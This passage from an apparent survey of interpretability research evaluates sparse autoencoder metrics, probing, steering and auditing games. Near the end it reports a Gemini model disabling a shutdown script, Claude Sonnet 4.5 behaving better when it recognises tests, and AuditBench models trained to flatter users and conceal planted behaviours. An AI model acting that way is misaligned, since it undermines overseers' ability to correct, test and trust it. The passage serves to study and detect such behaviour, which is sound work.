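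| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 10 latents, the mean is 0.025 and the threshold is about 0.04, so a difference has to be larger than the mean score to pass. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. With five runs, the same formula gives a multiplier of about 1.46 (the paper prints 1.0), and the threshold for automated interpretability falls to 0.006.

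These thresholds cover only repeated tests of one finished SAE, so a developer comparing designs also has to allow for random variation in training. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, each from three random starts, and calculated 34 scores at regular points during training. Only seven of the scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those measure basic properties such as reconstruction error, and the other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant came first for each random start. Chanin notes that this could easily happen by chance for any one score, but a developer who had trained each variant once would have seen only one of those winners.

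The scores also agreed with one another only when the SAEs were very different. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 across BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two levels of sparsity, and 0.08 across the four similar variants. Each figure comes from only four SAEs, but the low agreement among similar variants matters because developers usually use the scores to compare small design changes.

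### Scores that fall during training

A score that measures quality should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin followed the four more varied SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved.

TPP improved over training when the test ablated up to 10 latents, but fell for all four SAEs when it ablated 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four at 50 or more, and for both BatchTopK SAEs even at 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. A developer who relied on either score at 50 or more would conclude that an SAE works better before most of its training than after.

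Scores that fall as training continues are strong evidence against a metric but not proof, since longer training might conceivably make latents worse in a way that only TPP and SCR detect. Ruling that out requires knowing which features the SAE should have found.

### Comparing the scores with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations from SynthSAEBench-16k. It has 16,384 features, each with a random direction, and makes each activation by adding the directions of a few features at varying strengths. Some features are common and many are rare, and most form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as *pig* implies *mammal*. The SAE receives only the resulting activations.

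Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. To measure an SAE's true quality, he paired its decoder directions with the features' real directions and averaged the cosines of the pairs. He then ran artificial versions of the tests and computed the rank correlation between each score and this average.

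| Score | Latents used | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.87 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 10, 100, 500 | 0.42, 0.75, 0.71 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores can be too close to the maximum to distinguish good SAEs from worse ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP tracked quality better on features the SAE had no latents for than on those it should have learned, so it does not measure how well the SAE learned its features.

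Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose directions and activations were exactly those of the first 4,096 features. SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 latents the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs generally got lower scores. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE may need only one latent for the unwanted concept, but the test ablates a fixed number. The other ablated latents then belong to concepts the classifier may need.

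In SCR's defence, Karvonen and colleagues based their main results on 20 latents and had already warned that their comparisons between designs break down at 500. In Chanin's experiment, the correlation was still positive at 20 latents and turned negative at 50. But even with 10 latents, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often features occurred or how much their strength varied, though he had only five trained SAEs for each variation.

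Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they led. Sparse probing and RAVEL still support the case, as does absorption, which he did not audit. His comparison with true features leaves out automated interpretability, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model. How well the results carry over to language models depends on how closely the features in those models resemble the artificial ones.

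### Random models as a control

A score can also be tested on a case where there is nothing to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) did this for probes in NLP. A probe that predicts parts of speech from a model's activations may succeed because the activations contain them, or because the probe has learned which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations cannot contain these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 7 points, so its 97% is poor evidence about the model.

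Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers. They scored 100 latents from each SAE by "fuzzing", in which a judge reads a latent's description and decides whether the marked words in a passage activate it. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

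As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word fed to a trained model with new random numbers every time it appeared. The scores then dropped almost to chance. The judge was therefore detecting a real pattern in the random models, though not one they had learned. Latents from random models usually responded to only one or a few particular words, and a latent that responds only to *the* is easy to describe. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features. The average score did not reflect this difference. They claim only that the score cannot establish that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones.

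Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own comparison on Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model scored much higher than those from the random model on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. They suggest that the scoring method may explain part of the disagreement, since their judge picks out whole passages rather than marked words. It can't explain all of it, because Heap and colleagues also found similar scores when their judge worked with whole passages. TPP was higher for the random model, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that this metric was never meant for comparing different models, and that probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

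### Random autoencoders as a control

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and instead trained three partly random versions of each SAE. The first has a frozen decoder with fixed random directions. The second has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third has a frozen encoder, so which texts activate each latent is largely random. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents.

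| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across all the models and layers in the study, trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons do not establish that the two are equal. The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. However, those two scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tests.

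The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried raising the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. The RAVEL score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of both remained.

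Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents of a published SAE, which ruined its reconstructions. The SAE's scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability did not change beyond noise, but its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The first two scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore a weak control for probing, because the encoder can still learn.

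The frozen encoder is the better control for probing, and it scored 0.638. Guessing would score 0.50, so the frozen encoder beats guessing by about three-fifths as much as the trained SAE does. An SAE can therefore get most of a good probing score without learning when its latents should be active. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck. Chanin's other test gave similar results. An SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes, against 0.881 for the original, and 0.694 on automated interpretability, against 0.790. A judge would get about 0.694 by always answering "no".

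Korznikov and colleagues reported automated interpretability scores of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Half the examples in their test sets activated the latent and half did not, so guessing would score 0.50. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Learning in the encoder affects the score, but heavy restrictions on the decoder barely change it.

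Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, although it still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success did not carry over to real activations, where its handicapped versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design report the three baselines alongside it.

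### Stable averages, unstable latents

Averages hide another problem with automated interpretability. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same latents while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. It used four scoring methods on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In "detection", the judge answers questions about whole passages, as in SAEBench. In "simulation", it predicts how strongly each word activates the latent. "Purity" measures whether the strongest activations all fit the description.

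They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The ICC would be 1 if every latent kept its score when the procedure changed. An ICC below 0.5 means that most of the variation comes from the procedure. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly below zero. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
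|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some of the variation between collections may be genuine, because a latent for computer code has little to activate on in Wikipedia. But the scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, and drawing a new sample from the same collection should not affect them.

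These figures need not contradict Chanin's finding that automated interpretability varies by only 0.004 between runs, because his figure is an average over 1,000 latents, which can be steady even when individual scores vary. When he rescored the same 1,000 latents each time, the average varied by 0.002, as one would expect if each latent's score varied by about 0.002 × √1000 = 0.06. On a test with 14 passages, one changed answer moves a latent's score by 0.07.

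van der Ben and colleagues also compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs. The design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, and the procedure for more than that in every case. This might mean that the scores are too noisy to detect real differences between designs, or that the designs are about equally interpretable. Either way, a difference between scores from two papers that used different texts or different models says little about the SAEs.

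The instability matters less for the comparison of trained and random models. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, the method that was unreliable under every change, but they compared averages over many latents and used one procedure throughout. The instability matters more for choosing particular latents, for example to monitor or edit a model. For three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring latents from one draw of examples overlapped with those from another draw about as much as expected by chance. Two random sets of ten from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average, so the two lists would usually have none in common.

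## Do interpretability methods beat simple ones on practical tasks?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have mostly done worse than simple methods on practical tasks. Ordinary probes are usually better at detecting a chosen concept in a model's activations, and a written instruction is usually better at making the model express one. SAEs look more promising for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, though how they compare with other methods there is less clear. After several results like these, Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in 2025, and researchers still disagree about how much weight to give task results when choosing what to work on.

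### Probing with and without an SAE

The sae-probes score, which Chanin found the most reliable of six, ranks SAEs against one another but cannot show whether even the best is worth using. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using the same 113 data sets. The task in each data set is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one statement follows from another, or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The probes predicted the answer from Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token.

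An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation. The most common kind, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. An SAE probe does the same with only a few latents, here 16 or 128, as in k-sparse probing. An SAE loses some of the information in an activation, so the researchers expected SAE probes to do worse when good training data were plentiful. But an ordinary probe trained on few or faulty examples may learn accidental patterns in them, and the researchers hoped that starting from meaningful latents would prevent this.

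They measured each probe's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will often find an improvement, because some SAEs do well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection:

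gain = test AUC of the winner with SAE probes available − test AUC of the winner without them

Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The researchers would select the SAE probe because its validation AUC is higher, and the gain in test AUC would be 0.87 − 0.89 = −0.02. If they had selected by test AUC instead, adding candidates could never have lowered the result.

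With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 data sets, but the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

- **Scarce data:** they reduced the training set, in the extreme case to two examples.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they reversed up to half of the training labels.
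- **Distribution shift:** they tested the probes on altered texts from eight data sets, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. For label noise and distribution shift, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

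A latent that detected the phrase "living room" failed under distribution shift because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024. Much of the work on new designs had aimed at better reconstruction. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

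### Early gains that disappeared

Several early results in the same project had favoured SAEs. Each advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers put more effort into the baseline.

The clearest case began with a disagreement over whether SAE probes outperform ordinary ones. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that they did, slightly. Their SAE probes took each latent's highest value across all tokens in the text, instead of using only the last token. Their ordinary probe likewise took the highest value of each number in the activation. Taking the highest value suits latents, where a high value means that a concept is present, but the individual numbers in an activation have no such meaning. For example, two tokens with the activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3) would combine into (3, 3), which points in a different direction from either activation.

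Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens matter:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned direction v determines what the probe detects at each token.

| What the probes could use | Data sets on which the SAE probe won |
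|---|---|
| Both kinds: last token only | 2.2% |
| SAE probe: all tokens; ordinary probe: last token only | 19.6% |
| Both kinds: all tokens or the last one | 8.7% |

The middle row compares probes that differ in two ways, since the SAE probe uses latents and also more of the text. Anyone who saw only that row would credit the SAE with the benefit of the extra text. The numbers of wins are also small. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper reports 60 data sets.

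The second case concerned errors in a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to activate on ungrammatical text, and many sentences where it activated despite the label "grammatical" contained mistakes. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. But logistic regression, trained on the faulty labels, found the same kind of errors. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but since the two were about equally accurate overall, it must have been less accurate on the rest.

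In the third case, a latent for punctuation was surprisingly good at distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. This led the researchers to a flaw in the data: the AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts often ended in a space. They could have found this without an SAE, because the ordinary probe responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

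An extrinsic result always compares a tool with a baseline, so a weak baseline can make the tool look better than it is. Researchers can easily create a weak baseline by accident, because they spend far more time improving their own method than the one they compare it with. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into both. They also point out that SAEs made the flaws easier to find in practice, since websites already offer descriptions of many latents. Accuracy alone doesn't measure the time this saves.

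### Detecting harmful intent

At about the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a safety task (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that contain a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's refusals. A good probe has to work on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to do better on these, because it would have less room to learn irrelevant details.

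They used 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar prompts came from different collections and had different jailbreaks. Some looked harmful but weren't, because the team had added an instruction, such as putting the text in capitals, that a model can follow without helping anyone do harm.

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latents did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Probes with five or more latents came close to the ordinary probe and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they lost more accuracy than it did on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

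Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction can therefore look good enough on ordinary test data and still lack information that a probe needs on unfamiliar data.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had noticed by inspecting SAE latents that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training either kind of probe, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the SAE's use. The baseline was also nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best match it.

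Smith and colleagues later gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result. They also cited other groups' failures at probing, steering and unlearning, and reasoned that a major advance should not have so few clear successes. They could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept of it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

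### Steering a model

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, to push its answers towards a concept. The usual method adds a direction w to each activation x:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength. A researcher can take w from an SAE by choosing the latent whose description fits the concept.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with other methods for 500 concepts on two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

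score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If an answer gets 0 points on any of the three, its overall score is 0, so a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the strength using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

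They also tested how well the methods detect concepts in text. The detection column below gives the AUC, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
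| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It needs no training, yet it beat the SAE on both tasks.

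As with word vectors, success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. Across the nine methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both detection and steering, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.33, even though both tasks used the same concepts and models. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was almost the best method at detection but one of the worst at steering.

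The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words, and uses no activations, had an AUC of 0.914. A language model wrote the test passages, and its choice of words often revealed the concept.

Wu and colleagues attributed some of the SAEs' poor performance to the latents' automatic descriptions, which tend to mention particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching latents to tags that people had given their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the best matches. Steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA result in *AxBench* but below prompting.

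This shows that some latents steer well, which bad descriptions had hidden. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a suitable latent, so the result doesn't establish that SAEs can steer towards every concept a user might ask for. They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. That objection matters to someone studying how models represent concepts, but a developer who just wants the model to talk about baseball has no reason to give up the method that works best.

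### Keeping the less accurate probe

Some researchers accept lower accuracy to get a probe that people can inspect. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater of the bank Barclays studied AI agents that can call tools, for example to look up market data or send a message. Their probes use a model's activations just before each step to predict whether the step requires a tool and whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. They trained the probes on one collection of agent transcripts, then tested them on transcripts from that collection that they had not used in training and on a different benchmark.

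| Test | Gemma 3 27B: raw activations | SAE | GPT-OSS 20B: raw activations | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, same collection | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Risk level, same collection | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | 81.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | 52.9% | 43.7% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

Probes on raw activations did better than the SAE probes in seven of the eight comparisons. When predicting whether Gemma needed a tool, the SAE probe made about 50% more errors than the raw-activation probe. The risk figures for the first collection make the probes look better than they are, because most tool calls were low-risk. In the SAE test for GPT-OSS, a probe that always answered "low" would have been right on 88.8% of the steps, 1.5 points below the SAE probe.

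Tatsat and Shater nevertheless built their monitor on SAEs. They argue that a raw probe gives a warning without a reason, whereas an SAE probe shows which latents contributed, and that a bank needs such evidence for audits. Several of the latents that predicted risk for Gemma do look informative, since they concern passwords and logging in. The latents that predicted the need for a tool have vaguer descriptions, such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences".

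The two researchers set these latents to zero to check whether this changed the probe's prediction, but on only ten steps per model. Removing the top ten latents reversed four of the ten predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing the top 200 reversed only one of ten for Gemma. The researchers did not test whether the list of latents helps an auditor find the cause of a failure faster or more often, so their study measures the drawback of choosing the SAE but not the benefit.

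### What does a strong baseline show?

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that a strong baseline can imply two things. One is that the task was easier than it seemed, so an SAE's success at it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability of any kind is needed less often than researchers thought.

The second implication depends on the baseline. In an auditing game, where investigators look for behaviour that someone planted in a model, searching the training data by meaning worked well. Marks took this as evidence against the need for interpretability in general, because the search does not look inside the model. But when an ordinary probe reveals a flaw in a data set, much of the credit only passes to another interpretability method. Marks made an exception for probes used purely as classifiers, which he counted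 as ordinary machine learning.

Marks also doubted that the probing experiments had tested the central claim about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, whose latents captured every concept in the model, might not produce better probes for unfamiliar data. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind post and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, replied that he would have accepted results close to the baseline, but that results clearly below it suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should do better.

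Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, proposed a different way to reconcile the results. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a concept, and SAEs lose because other methods can use that concept directly. A probe is trained on labelled examples using the full activation, and a prompt can name the concept. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but an SAE gives them a list of candidates.

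This division fits most of the evidence, including DeepMind's accidental discovery about questions in its training prompts. But SAEs should be compared with simpler methods for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find the same data flaws they had found with SAEs, although they note that a probe reveals only the most prominent pattern, while an SAE can separate several. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers said it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations.

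Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in a third kind of problem, where people know which concept they want to control but have no data that isolate it. One example is removing the influence of gender from a classifier of professions without any texts labelled by gender. He and his colleagues had done this with SAEs, but someone later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was too easy, not that the problem was unimportant. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise often, since developers could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

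### Proxy tasks as a research policy

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) drew a broader conclusion from the SAE results. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but felt this had taught them little compared with a few experiments on tasks, because nobody knew what level of error would make an SAE useful.

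They now recommend that researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to find an aim that colleagues have planted in a current one. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher of real progress towards the goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

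Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour it seemed to reveal.

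In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations.

A proxy task is an extrinsic test, but it only stands in for the real goal. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, and to change the task when they find one.

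### Understanding as a goal in itself

Critics of this policy think it will discourage the most valuable research. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on the post that nobody can say in advance what a major discovery will be good for. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its applications, least of all within ten years. The Google DeepMind team had conceded in the post that undirected research might produce more of the greatest breakthroughs, and wanted some of the field to pursue it. But the team thought too many researchers were already doing so, because they enjoy it.

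One of the Google DeepMind team's own examples gives the critics some support. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two exploring what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant, with no task in mind. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character, and only then tested whether strengthening it makes jailbreaks less effective. The Google DeepMind team thinks the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task. It attributes the group's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

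Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, replied a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the aim of understanding neural networks completely. He compares task-driven work to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a very different future model.

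Gao still wants measurement. One of his proposed tests replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model still performs as well. This test is intrinsic, but much harder than asking a judge whether a description fits. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He reports progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. His team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models specially trained to be easy to interpret.

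A commenter questioned whether full understanding is possible, since no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, it is hard to see how this differs from the pragmatic approach.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that the two aims, understanding models and performing well on tasks, cannot coexist once both count as measures of success, because "the metric one eats the other". Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that skip it, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat a baseline, whether or not they explain anything. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the history of SAEs shows that researchers can also lose sight of understanding when they compete on reconstruction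 error instead of task results.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes to combine the two approaches by training AI assistants to interpret other models. The assistant learns a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activations. In one version, an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list alone. Developers can improve the assistant with more data and computing power, and can check many of its answers against what the model does. A correct prediction shows that the list contained useful information, but not that a person reading the list would have reached the same answer.

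## Do interpretability tools help the person or agent who uses them?

Interpretability tools help some AI agents find behaviours that researchers have planted in a model, but mostly when the model is already easy to audit. In the largest test of this kind, an agent gained more from better prompting methods than from tools that examine the model's internals. For behaviours that nobody planted, three leading tools gave an agent no advantage over reading the conversation. Explanations made human fraud analysts more confident but did not measurably improve their decisions.

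### Auditing games and uplift

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that was deliberately planted in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and then trained it to hide this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three discovered it. SAEs were among the tools they used.

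Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure how much a tool helps:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

An investigator without the tool can still talk to the model, so the baseline is rarely zero.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Later in 2025, Marks and several of the same colleagues gave this model to AI agents, which can start again without knowing the answer. But researchers still had only a handful of models to audit, too few to draw general conclusions about which tools work.

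### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for such games. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it.

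Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post about the project that the document-trained models confessed to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The team therefore trained every model to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method trains the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of planting method and concealment method.

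The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if a judge model found the right answer among them. This standard is generous because a real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

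Some tools are "black-box", meaning they need no access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer. The team also made "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

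| Added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
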